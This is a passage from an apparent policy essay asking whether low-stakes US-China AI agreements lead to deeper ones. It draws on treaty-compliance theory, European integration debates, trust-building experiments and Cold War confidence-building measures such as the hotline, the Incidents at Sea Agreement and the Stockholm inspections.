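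Finally, talks can relieve the pressure to act, because a minister who faces demands for a ban can point to the process in Geneva. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, complained after the conference that armies were already using the technology while governments delayed. The Mediterranean Plan, an agreement against marine pollution, may be an example from outside arms control. According to Downs and colleagues, its members reached consensus by removing any meaningful limits on dumping, and pollution increased. The members could still point to the plan, although nobody can say whether they would have done more without it.

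Talks can also increase the pressure. A review conference gives campaigners a date to work towards and journalists something to report. Løvold could tell his readers which governments had objected to which words only because there was a text to object to.

### What good compliance proves

In the early 1990s Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and several other scholars argued that governments mostly keep their treaties with little threat of punishment. When governments broke a rule, they thought, it was usually because the wording was unclear, they lacked the means to comply, or they faced an economic or social change they couldn't control. Their remedies were better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each government was doing. This is encouraging for people who favour small steps, because governments that keep their existing promises can presumably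 make bigger ones and keep those too.

Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance with treaties was high but denied that it would stay high under more demanding ones. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts few wrong notes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. Governments similarly choose the commitments they will be judged on, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break.

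To allow for this, Downs and colleagues measured the "depth of cooperation", or how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose two rivals each intend to build 100 missiles. They sign a treaty that allows 98, and both comply fully, but each has given up only two missiles. If they then agree on a limit of 60, each has to give up 40, and their full compliance with the first treaty is almost no guide to whether they will.

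Deeper treaties also need stronger enforcement. In a model of a trade agreement, Downs and colleagues assumed that two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% if they had no treaty. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more if it cheats while the other complies. As the cuts get deeper, this temptation grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Each country can deter the other by threatening to suspend the treaty for some time after a violation. In symbols, the threat works if

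G ≤ B × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

where G is the extra gain from cheating for one period, B is what the treaty is worth to the country in each period, T is the length of the suspension, and δ is the value today of a benefit that arrives one period later.

Downs and colleagues set the discount factor δ at 0.95. A two-period suspension was then enough to enforce a tariff cut of 5%. Deeper cuts needed longer suspensions, and no threat could support a cut deeper than 37.19%. Enforcing that cut takes the threat of abandoning the treaty for ever, which would make a country lose nineteen times the treaty's benefit per period. If a country would gain more than that by cheating, no suspension will deter it. The exact percentages depend on the assumptions, but a country's compliance with a 5% cut clearly can't show that it would comply with a 40% cut.

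Cold War arms control offers some support. The interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles at what the two sides already had or were building, and let them add missiles on submarines. The SALT II treaty, signed in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Limits like these were easy to comply with. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was much more ambitious, and governments repeatedly broke it. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded the 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons, and Japan violated the treaty systematically and often in secret.

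The treaties at the end of the Cold War fit less well. The one on intermediate-range missiles abolished a class of weapons, and START cut strategic warheads by about 40%, without any provision for punishing violators. Downs and colleagues admit they have "no easy answer". They suggest the cuts look deep only compared with what the old Soviet system would have built, and that system was disappearing. But Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed the missile treaty in December 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. The explanation works only if Gorbachev's reforms had already changed what his government wanted.

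The 2024 US-China statement on nuclear weapons has almost no depth by this measure. MacCarthy and Schonander regard it as a possible model for other understandings on AI, but they point out that the two sides negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement.

Downs and colleagues allow that cooperation "may begin with agreements that require little enforcement", and they credit changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas with more progress than all dispute settlement and enforcement together. Both points can support a defense of small steps. An agreement's depth depends on what a state would have done without it, and negotiations may change that. Studies of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer found that governments cut the harmful chemicals by about as much as they were already prepared to, and most of the cuts came before ratification. But some companies may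 have switched to substitutes early because they saw the treaty coming. Small agreements can also create the means of enforcing larger ones, as the tanker certificates did for the limits on oil pollution, although inspectors are of little use if no government is willing to punish the violations they find.

### Hoffmann's artichoke and Haas's doubts

According to Niemann and Schmitter, in *Neofunctionalism*, Ernst Haas's theory that cooperation spreads from one economic sector to the next was at its height until the mid-1960s. When the European Commission tried to extend its powers in 1965, de Gaulle withdrew French ministers from the Community's meetings. Stanley Hoffmann, a political scientist at Harvard, thought the setback revealed a limit in the theory. Economic integration worked because each government accepted losses on some matters in return for an overall gain. In *Obstinate or Obsolete?*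 (1966), Hoffmann argued that governments don't reason this way about foreign policy and defence. On vital issues "nobody wants to be fooled", and gains on lesser issues can't make up for a loss.

Supporters of integration had hoped to eat away sovereignty leaf by leaf, like an artichoke. Hoffmann replied that an artichoke has a heart, and that governments grow more watchful as the leaves around it disappear. He also compared the negotiators to swimmers who leave the shore quickly and reach the deepest, stormiest water just as they begin to tire, without having settled where they are going or how far it is. His argument is much closer to the view that small agreements do harm than to the view that they change nothing. He believed they worked, within limits, and that their success brought governments to the hardest questions tired and suspicious.

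It mattered to him that the six governments had not agreed on a final goal. They could abolish tariffs without agreeing whether they were building a new great power or an alternative to power politics, but they could not run a common foreign policy that way. The United States and China could likewise agree on how to test a model while disagreeing about whether anyone should ever stop training larger ones. The tests would be useful, but each new agreement would bring the two countries closer to having to confront that disagreement.

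Haas took much of this seriously. In a new preface to *The Uniting of Europe* in 1968, he regretted having left national feeling out of his theory. *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies* (Rosamond, 2005) quotes him writing in 1975 that he and his colleagues had not allowed for the possibility that "actors' motives change". A government that valued integration for one reason might come to want something else. In *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration*, Haas (1976) listed three assumptions that no longer held for European governments: that they were moving towards a definite set of institutions, that they reliably put their partners ahead of outsiders when the two conflicted, and that they were willing to decide things in small separate steps. They had become less willing to do so because they had noticed how many of their problems were connected.

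The last of these doubts is the most damaging to a programme of small AI agreements. An incident channel is hard to keep separate from chip exports, trade and military rivalry if officials on both sides see how each affects the others. MacCarthy and Schonander want this separation, with export controls left out of the risk talks. Haas's experience suggests that the separation becomes harder to maintain as the talks become more important.

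His theory did recover. European integration sped up again in the late 1980s, and in 2004 Haas declared that his approach was "no longer obsolescent". Rosamond thinks readers had been wrong to read the 1975 book as declaring the theory dead. The best reply to Hoffmann is that in 1992 most of the Community's members agreed to give up their national currencies, which de Gaulle would not have considered a minor matter. Evidently the line between ordinary and vital interests can move, and decades of cooperation on lesser matters probably helped to move it. Hoffmann himself compared governments bound by many small agreements to Gulliver tied down by the Lilliputians, who was restrained by the ropes even though he could still break free.

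But Haas had always attached conditions to spillover. He expected it among industrial democracies with strong interest groups and parties. The members of the Community also shared a court and an American military guarantee. The United States and China share neither, and only one of them is a democracy. The Europeans cooperated on coal, tariffs and farm prices for decades before they had to decide about their currencies. Washington and Beijing already treat frontier AI as vital, so on Hoffmann's view they have few lower-stakes issues to work through before they reach their vital interests.

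### Four points of disagreement

The three positions lead to different predictions on each of four points: whether trust survives when the stakes rise, whether later negotiators reuse people and procedures from earlier talks, whether deadlock spreads, and what started the talks on frontier AI.

| Point of disagreement | If small steps help | If lower-stakes talks do harm | If interest decides |
|---|---|---|---|
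| Trust when the stakes rise | Governments that kept small promises accept larger ones, or lighter checks | Empty promises and obstruction leave less trust than before | Trust lasts until cheating pays, whatever happened earlier |
| Reuse of people and procedures | Veterans and tested methods make later talks faster or better | Tired staff, weak wording and the veto come back too | Some reuse, but governments could easily have found substitutes |
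| Spread of deadlock | Rare: negotiators learn from it or move to another forum | Common: it reaches other forums and neighbouring subjects | Two subjects stall together only where the same interests clash |
| Start of the frontier AI talks | Earlier contacts opened the way and shaped the agenda | The talks began late, or only after governments avoided the old forums | A sudden danger to both sides, with or without earlier contacts |

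The predictions about reuse are the hardest to tell apart, because all three positions allow for it. Deadlock is easier to study, because when the same governments fail to agree on two subjects, researchers can check whether the governments objected for the same reasons and whether they still agreed on a third subject where their interests were compatible.

The timing of the frontier talks suggests that interest prompted them. MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model to the public. Within six weeks, Trump and Xi had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. A shock like that can explain why the two governments began talking when they did, but not what they had ready to discuss or who was able to do the talking. Earlier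 work may still have made a difference to both.

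## Whether trust earned at low stakes holds at high stakes

A government that keeps a small promise may be trustworthy, or it may be waiting to break a promise when it has more to gain. Game theorists have worked out when an observer can tell the difference, and economists have tested much of their reasoning on students. In the game theorists' models, stakes are what a party can gain or lose, not the harm to the world.

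### An opportunist who waits

Suppose two parties cooperate on a first issue at stake x1 and then on a second at stake x2. One of them may be an opportunist. For each unit of stake, an opportunist earns c if both sides cooperate and b if it betrays a partner who trusts it, where b is greater than c. Cooperation ends after a betrayal, so it can do this only once. The discount factor, d, works as it did in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues. The opportunist betrays its partner in the first round only if

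b·x1 > c·x1 + d·b·x2

The left side is what it earns by betraying at once, and the right side is what it earns by cooperating first and betraying afterwards. Rearranged, this means that it waits whenever

x2 / x1 > (b − c) / (d·b)

If b is 2, c is 1 and d is 0.9, the right side is about 0.56. With a first stake of 10, betraying at once earns 20. If the second stake is also 10, waiting earns 10 + 18 = 28. The opportunist would betray at once only if the second stake were below about 5.6. People who want to start small expect the stakes to rise, and with rising stakes this opportunist always behaves well in the first round. An honest partner does too, so an observer who thought the two equally likely beforehand should still think so after the first round.

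A successful first round can still reveal competence, and the Chayeses blamed many broken treaties on a lack of it. A government that answers its hotline promptly and files its reports on time has shown that its ministries can do what it promises, but not that it will want to when it has more to gain from cheating.

The opportunist will also wait only if it thinks a second round is likely enough. If it sees only a 50% chance that the second issue will come up, waiting at equal stakes is worth 10 + 9 = 19, so it takes the 20 immediately. Good behaviour in a small agreement is therefore better evidence of trustworthiness when nobody expects a bigger one to follow. Advocates who announce that an incident channel is the first step towards a cap on training give an opportunist a reason to wait.

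### Fear of being betrayed first

Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* studies partners who set their stakes together but decide separately whether to cooperate. Neither knows whether the other would gain from betrayal, so an opportunist may also have to worry about facing another opportunist. In the best arrangements for such partners, the stakes generally start small and grow. Honest partners and opportunists soon behave differently, and two honest partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were about each other at first.

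The example above changes if the opportunist fears betrayal. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that its partner is another opportunist who will betray it at once. A betrayed party loses 2 per unit of stake, and if both betray in the same round, neither gains anything. Betraying at once now earns 10 on average, because it succeeds half the time. The table shows what waiting is worth after a first stake of 10.

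| Second stake | Waiting, if the partner is certainly honest (betraying at once earns 20) | Waiting, if the partner may betray first (betraying at once earns 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 28 | 4 |
| 15 | 37 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 46 | 13 |
| 100 | 190 | 85 |

The frightened opportunist betrays in the first round unless the second stake is at least two-thirds larger than the first. If the stakes rise from 10 to 15, it betrays right away and is exposed. If they rise from 10 to 100, the larger prize is worth the risk of waiting, so it cooperates in the first round, which again reveals nothing.

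This calculation covers only two rounds, which makes gradual growth look better than it would over a longer series. If a third round follows at 22.5, an opportunist who gets through the first can wait for the third, and waiting is then worth about 20 instead of 8.5. Gradual increases reveal less about a partner when everyone can see that much larger stakes are coming. In Watson's model, the partners avoid this problem by committing to a whole schedule of stakes. But governments can nearly always renegotiate, and when Watson's earlier work required the schedule to survive renegotiation, the two types took longer to separate.

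Small steps can also protect a country from cheating without revealing the other side's intentions. According to a research grant on starting small, listed in the database Grantome, a huge arms reduction made quickly would be disastrous for a country that complied while the other side cheated. Countries therefore tend to reduce their arms in phases. This protects the honest side during the early phases, but the last phase can still be a disaster if the other side has waited until then to cheat.

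### First steps that an opportunist would refuse

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) proposes making the first step riskier, because trustworthy governments can reassure each other if they will take greater risks for the sake of cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Kydd applied the idea to Mikhail Gorbachev. The inspections of military exercises that the Soviet Union accepted in Stockholm in 1986 fit it well, since a government planning a surprise attack would have had more to lose by admitting inspectors.

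In Kydd's model, benign and hostile governments lose equally when a partner exploits them. But a hostile government that cooperates also gives up a chance to exploit its partner, which a benign government wouldn't want. A benign government will therefore risk a range of first steps that a hostile one won't. Hostile governments will also take steps smaller than these and wait for a better chance to exploit their partner, while even benign governments are too afraid to take larger ones.

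*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested this with 321 people at Purdue University, almost all undergraduates. The experimenters paired players at random and told each one whether they were benign or hostile, but gave them only the odds that their partner was benign, which were one in three, one in two or two in three. In the second round, a benign player earned a dollar if both cooperated and 67 cents for exploiting a cooperative partner. For a hostile player these two payments were reversed. The first round used the same payments multiplied by a number between 0.2 and 2.

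In this game, a hostile player who cooperates in the first round gives up a third of a dollar times the multiplier, but may fool a benign partner and gain an extra two-thirds of a dollar in the second. If benign players trust only those who cooperated earlier, this deception is profitable whenever the multiplier is less than twice the chance that the partner is benign. When that chance is one in three, the first round must be worth at least two-thirds as much as the second to deter a hostile player. When it is two in three, the first round must be worth at least a third more than the second. Low-stakes cooperation is therefore more informative when players distrust each other, because a hostile player who expects to meet another hostile player has less to gain by waiting to defect.

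The players behaved roughly as Kydd predicted, but less cooperatively. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, benign players made under 60% of the cooperative moves, so cooperation was only slightly better evidence that a player was benign than the opening odds were. When the first round was worth twice as much as the second, benign players made nearly 85% of the cooperative moves, but far fewer of them cooperated. Two benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round after a first round of intermediate value, but they still did so only a little over 40% of the time, or 54% under the most favourable conditions. In 14 of the 18 combinations of odds and multipliers, Kydd's model predicts that benign pairs should always have succeeded.

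Many benign players were too pessimistic. They refused to cooperate 43% of the time in situations where cooperating had higher expected earnings. In one such situation, refusing reduced their expected earnings from 91 to 65 cents. Those who refused were also worse at guessing what kind of partner they had. Benign pairs succeeded less often when the initial odds of having a benign partner were low, contrary to Kydd's claim that initial mistrust is no obstacle.

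Strict enforcement can also make cooperation less informative. According to *Trust cooperation and the tradeoffs of reciprocity*, a state that reliably answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection gives hostile states a strong reason to behave. Their good behaviour then reveals less about them. Two governments might therefore comply perfectly with a closely monitored AI agreement and still have no basis for relaxing the monitoring in the next agreement. They may accept this if they can monitor the next one just as closely.

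### How much larger the next step can be

In 2006 Andreoni and Samuelson studied how best to divide a fixed total stake between two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate, but each earns more by defecting. Their subjects could keep tokens or give them to a partner, who received three times as many. Pairs earned most when about a third of the stake was in the first round and two-thirds in the second. Moving more of the stake into the second round made it safer to cooperate in the first, but first-round cooperation became a poorer predictor of second-round cooperation, and defecting in the second round became more tempting.

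Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, in *Building rational cooperation on their own*, let players propose how to divide the stakes between rounds. In two sessions with 44 students, the share favouring a smaller first round rose from 36% to 54% over 20 games with changing partners. In a longer session with 22 students, it rose from 45% to 64%. Over the last ten games of the shorter sessions, pairs earned about 10% more than pairs whose division a computer had chosen at random.

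Players also earned more when they chose a fairly even division than when the computer assigned them the same one. Proposing a balanced division may show a partner that the proposer intends to cooperate. But cooperative people may also be more likely to propose one, and the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations. Starting small also doesn't guarantee cooperation later. In the 2006 experiment, it raised total earnings, but cooperation in a large second round was still low.

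Four economists tested more directly whether the size of the jump in stakes matters, in a 2010 experiment at Renmin University in Beijing. They put 256 people, mostly students, into groups of four that stayed together for twelve rounds. In each round, every member decided, without talking to the others, whether to pay a set number of points into a common pool. If all four paid, each got back double the payment. If anyone refused, those who had paid lost the points they had put in. Nobody could profit from another's loss, so the main reason to refuse was doubt that the others would pay.

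For the first six rounds, some groups faced a high payment (14 points in most sessions), some faced a payment of 2 points, and some started at 2 points and went up by 2 each round. From the seventh round on, every group faced the high payment. In the seventh round, all four members paid in 67% of the groups that had increased gradually, 33% of those that had jumped from 2 points to the high payment, and 17% of those that had started high. These rates hardly changed in the remaining rounds.

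The groups whose required payment jumped are the closest parallel to a long series of easy talks followed by a hard one. About 70% of them had succeeded when the payment was 2 points. When it rose sevenfold, the share of individuals willing to pay fell by only about 15 percentage points, but a single refusal made a round fail. If four people each have a 90% chance of paying, all four will pay about 66% of the time, but if each has a 75% chance, that falls to 32%. For the same reason, an agreement between two governments is less fragile than one that needs dozens.

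Groups that jumped to high stakes after six rounds at low stakes did not do significantly better than groups that started high. There were only 18 groups of each kind, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Groups whose stakes rose gradually did better than those that jumped, but the difference was only borderline significant.

Groups also rarely recovered right after a failed round, with fewer than one in five succeeding in the next. This gives some support to critics who fear that attempting a difficult agreement too early will entrench a deadlock. But the players couldn't discuss what had gone wrong and didn't know how many others had refused, whereas diplomats usually know who objected.

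The economists then shuffled everyone into new groups at the high payment. At first, 86% of people from gradual groups paid, against 74% of the others. The difference disappeared by the next round, probably because those from gradual groups had found their new partners less dependable. Their confidence carried over to the new groups, but lasted only one round without fresh evidence. A new administration in Washington might similarly be willing to give Beijing the benefit of the doubt for a short time.

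Offerman and van der Veen (2013) studied groups whose cooperation had already broken down and found that a large subsidy for cooperating worked better when introduced all at once than gradually. Gradual steps may therefore suit parties that already cooperate better than those in a deadlock, who may need a sudden change in what they gain by cooperating. *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* reports a newer online experiment that supports starting small. One player had to judge another's reputation, and earned more in the versions with rising stakes than in the version with equal stakes.

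### Adding members slowly

An agreement can also grow by admitting more members. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber had each player choose a number from 1 to 7. Each player earned 90 cents if all chose 7, but a player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 lost 30 cents. In all five groups that started with twelve people, the lowest choice fell to 1.

Weber then started with pairs, nearly all of which settled on 7, and slowly added newcomers until each group had twelve members. In nine groups the newcomers had seen the earlier results. Three of these groups stayed at 7 for at least two rounds at full size and two others stayed between 3 and 5, but four fell to 1. In three more groups the newcomers knew nothing of the earlier results, and all three had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members. In one group the lowest choice dropped by one whenever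 somebody joined, and members came to expect this and began to lower their own choices in advance.

In a follow-up, Weber let four people decide how fast their groups should grow. All four went too fast at first. Two started again more slowly and ended with twelve people choosing 6 or 7. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players leave groups and merge them, and large, efficient groups grew from small ones in most of their communities. But *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* found that if the most rewarding choice is risky enough, the behaviour of ten people does not predict that of a larger group.

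A US-China agreement that later admits other countries would resemble Weber's successful groups only if the newcomers could see how well the first two had complied. The two governments might prefer to keep inspection reports secret, but then a third government would know as little as the newcomers did in the groups that failed.

### Habits and mental load

In all these experiments the later game was much like the earlier one, with higher stakes, new partners or more players. But AI negotiators may move from one kind of problem to another, or deal with several at once. *Behavioral Spillovers and Cognitive Load in Multiple Games* (Bednar, Chen and colleagues, 2010) studied 212 students at the University of Michigan. Some played a single game for at least 200 rounds, while others played two different games at the same time against different opponents. The four games used were the prisoner's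 dilemma, two games that rewarded players for taking turns, and one in which the selfish choice was best for everyone.

Playing two games at once made people worse at the harder games but hardly any worse at the easy one. In the prisoner's dilemma and the two turn-taking games combined, pairs reached the best joint outcome 54% of the time when they played one game and 36% when they played two. The decline in the prisoner's dilemma alone, from 56% to 41%, could have been chance.

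The students also carried habits between games. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players chose selfishly 46% of the time if their other game rewarded selfishness and 23% if it strongly rewarded taking turns, though this difference was only weakly significant. The evidence that helpful habits carried over was stronger. In the harder of the two turn-taking games, both players cooperated 31% of the time if they were also playing the prisoner's dilemma and 11% if they were also playing the other turn-taking game. According to a review by Chang, a later experiment by Liu and colleagues also found that players carried habits between the two kinds of game.

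The other studies that Bednar and colleagues review have mixed results. Falk, Fischbacher and Gächter found no spillover between two identical games. Cason and Gangadharan found that people contributed less to a shared project while also competing in a market. A government that wants to share safety tests while restricting chip exports is in a similar position, although different officials may handle the two subjects. The drop in performance fits the complaint about overloaded negotiators, but it came from playing games simultaneously, so it gives no reason to think that an official who has finished one negotiation will be worse at the next.

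### From students to states

The sums in these experiments were tiny. In Beijing, the high payment of 14 points was worth about a third of a yuan, or five US cents. Small sums can still test the models' logic, because the models depend on the ratio between one stake and the next. But no student faced a loss she could never recover from, and some governments fear that falling behind in AI would be such a loss.

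Yoder and Haynes argue that if policymakers are more rational than students, they should follow Kydd's model more closely, and benign governments would succeed more often than benign students did. But experience may not make policymakers more rational. They cite Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006), in which military officers collected less information than students and were less willing to do nothing. Leaders also answer to parliaments, party factions and armed forces, and the government that made a promise may not be the one that has to keep it.

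States can talk, inspect and spy on each other, and write exceptions into an agreement. The experimenters deliberately withheld these options, which should make cooperation easier for states than it was for the students in Beijing. But governments rarely know how much an issue is worth to the other side, while most of the students could read each other's payoffs from a table. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what helps and hinders cooperation than about how often two governments would manage to cooperate.

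### What this means for AI talks

The number of meetings is a poor measure of progress towards trust. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and the incident channel required so little of each government that an opportunist would have accepted both. A more revealing first step would be to let the other side's experts test a model before its release, or to admit inspectors to one large data centre. A government that was secretly training a forbidden system would risk being caught, but even an honest one would risk having secrets stolen, so the visit would have to be limited enough for it to accept.

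The size of the next step matters as much. Inspectors could visit one data centre, then five, then every site above a certain size, before either government had to accept a cap on training. Going straight from an incident channel to a cap would be more like the laboratory jump from 2 points to 14, however many times the two sides had tested the channel. Everyone in the laboratory could see how large a step was, but Washington and Beijing may value the same inspection very differently, especially if one thinks it is ahead. They may discover that a step was too large only when one of them refuses to take it.

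## Cold War hotlines, incident rules and troop notifications

People who want to start with lower-stakes AI issues often cite the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union kept reaching agreements despite expecting the worst of each other. They set up a hotline in 1963, and by 1991 they were inspecting each other's bases and destroying thousands of weapons. It is much harder to establish whether the early agreements helped produce the later ones.

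### Kennedy's initiatives of 1963

On 10 June 1963 President John F. Kennedy told graduates at American University that Americans should reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union. He promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. Five days later Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, announced that his country would stop making strategic bombers. The two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June. On 5 August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which allows nuclear tests only underground. According to Russia Matters, over the following months both sides announced cuts in military spending and in the production of material for nuclear weapons, without negotiating the details.

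Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, had recommended something very similar in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a series of conciliatory steps and invites the other to respond with steps of its own choosing. It then carries out its own first few steps on schedule, even if the other side has promised nothing. Each step must be easy to verify and must not weaken the country's ability to retaliate. If the other side responds, the next steps can be larger. The two sides don't have to agree in advance on what counts as a fair exchange, so neither can hold up the process by haggling.

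The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated 1963 as a trial of this theory in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967). He found that each side answered the other's gestures and tension fell until that autumn, when the American government became reluctant to go further. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) adds that Etzioni missed some later moves under Lyndon Johnson.

The dates fit the theory less well than this account suggests. The Soviet delegate in Geneva had accepted the hotline in early April, and the two sides opened direct negotiations on it on 9 April, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Cool To U.K. “Hot Line” Interest*, so Kennedy's speech two months later cannot have persuaded Moscow to agree. The speech did not start the test ban talks either. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* describes a joint American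 and British letter that April offering to send senior representatives to Khrushchev. The arrangements were far enough along by the time of the speech for Kennedy to announce in it that talks would soon begin in Moscow, as the department's *Editorial Note* records.

The hotline can't have done much for the test ban either, because it began operating only on 30 August, more than three weeks after the treaty was signed. Its supporters could still say that the agreement to set it up was a useful precedent. Kennedy (1963), in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, called it a "limited but practical step forward" and hoped that broader measures would follow. But the agreement came ten days after he had announced the Moscow talks, so it can't have prompted them.

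Earlier work on testing is a better candidate. Governments had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958, and Goodby, an American diplomat who took part, credits a small federal agency that combined technical and political expertise. But the negotiators never settled the hardest issue, how many inspections each side would allow on its territory to check for underground tests. They left underground tests out of the treaty, and seismic experts spent decades working on how to check for them.

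Under Kydd's model, the exchange of gestures also revealed little about intentions. Missiles were already replacing bombers, so a hostile Soviet government could have stopped making bombers too. Steps that don't endanger the country taking them, which Osgood insisted on, are easier to start but less informative. The gestures may have shown each leader that the other wanted to negotiate that summer, which is useful but far from enough to establish trust.

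The hotline did prove useful later. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used it to explain the movements of its fleet in the Mediterranean, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements*. The two sides used it again in the war of 1973. Between those wars, they agreed to add satellite links. The larger negotiation helped the smaller one in this case, because the delegations to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) set up the group that worked out the improvements. The risk reduction centres that the two governments agreed on in 1987 became part of arms control itself, carrying the notifications their treaties require, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*.

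### Incidents at sea

In 1967 American and Soviet warships collided on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The collisions caused only dents and broken guardrails, but Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, suggested that American captains might in future use their weapons. *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* (Griffiths, 2010) quotes the Soviet navy's commander, Sergei Gorshkov, as saying it was "not hard to imagine" what would happen if ships started shooting whenever they collided. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and representatives of the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

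The agreement sets rules for how captains and pilots behave when they meet. They may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, shine lights at their bridges or disrupt their formations, and ships spying on others must keep a safe distance. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each navy normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft. Complaints go through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and delegations meet every year to review what has happened. The agreement does not limit the size of either navy.

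Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the Americans at the first review in 1973, told his delegation to listen as much as they talked and to show no interest in Soviet secrets. According to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016), the airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When his counterpart, Admiral Alekseyev, demanded at the outset to know where it was, Weinel answered that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people what an honest man Weinel was. At the same meeting, the delegates noticed that the rules didn't protect merchant ships, and within days the two governments signed a protocol to correct this. This is a small but clear case of the functional pressure that Haas described.

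The reviews also continued when relations were terrible. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea in April 1980. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review, but a Pentagon lawyer objected that the Americans could seek redress there and that a postponement might let Moscow treat the agreement as broken. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that the Americans went to Moscow two weeks later but declined the lavish excursions. Their hosts repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

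In September 1983, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, and the Soviet navy harassed American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement, and the harassment stopped, according to the American admiral commanding the Pacific Fleet. In 1985 the Americans delayed the review by six months because a Soviet sentry had killed an American officer in East Germany, but they still held it.

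There is reasonable evidence that these measures made the seas safer. Incidents became much rarer and less severe after 1972, according to an Air University review of Winkler's book, and Navy Secretary John Lehman judged in 1985 that they were "way down" from the 1960s. Lehman gave no figures, and the agreement came during a period of warmer relations that might have reduced incidents anyway. But relations had cooled by 1980, and Lehman still thought things were improving in 1983. He could also point out that certain kinds of harassment stopped after the Americans complained about them at a review, and that the Americans changed their procedures after the Soviets complained about how American fighters approached their bombers.

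The agreement may have lasted partly because the Soviet navy had its own interest in it. Captain Edward Melanson, who served on the American delegation, thought Soviet officers valued direct dealings with the US Navy because these set them apart from the other Soviet services. The officers somewhat resembled the domestic supporters in Urpelainen's model, although they were in the military and couldn't lobby in public.

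The agreement's influence spread to other countries and related issues. Eleven other countries signed similar agreements with the Soviet Union or Russia. In 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ships that were sailing through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea, where the 1972 rules didn't apply. Admirals discussed the collision at the annual review four months later and made recommendations to their governments, which agreed on a common interpretation of the law on such passages the following year. But the agreement didn't lead to any limit on the navies. Moscow wanted one, but Washington refused throughout, even after seventeen years of successful reviews, because the United States had the stronger navy and saw no reason to give up its advantage.

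### Troop notifications from Helsinki to Stockholm

In Europe, notification rules came before large cuts in weapons. Thirty-five countries agreed at Helsinki in 1975 to announce their largest military exercises in advance, among many other political commitments. At Stockholm in 1986 they adopted much stricter rules, which the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* sets out.

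| Measure | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises that require notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Foreign observers | Voluntary invitation | Compulsory invitation from 17,000 troops |
| Longer-range forecasts | None | One year ahead above 40,000 troops, two years above 75,000 |
| Inspections | None | Compulsory, up to three a year in each country |
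| Soviet territory covered | A strip 250 km deep along its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |

The forecasts made surprise attack harder, because an army that wanted to assemble 80,000 troops under cover of an exercise had to announce it two years ahead or visibly break the rules. Inspections let other countries check for unannounced exercises. A government that suspected one could name an area and ask to inspect it. The receiving government had to answer within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36, and it could not delay them by disputing the reasons for the request. The inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both, but could not enter restricted sites, vehicles or ships.

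These inspections were limited enough for a nervous government to accept. No country had to receive more than three a year, or more than one from the same state, so an ally could use up part of the quota on a friendly visit. Still, the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported at the time that the Soviet Union had never before given foreigners an automatic right to inspect conventional forces deep inside its territory.

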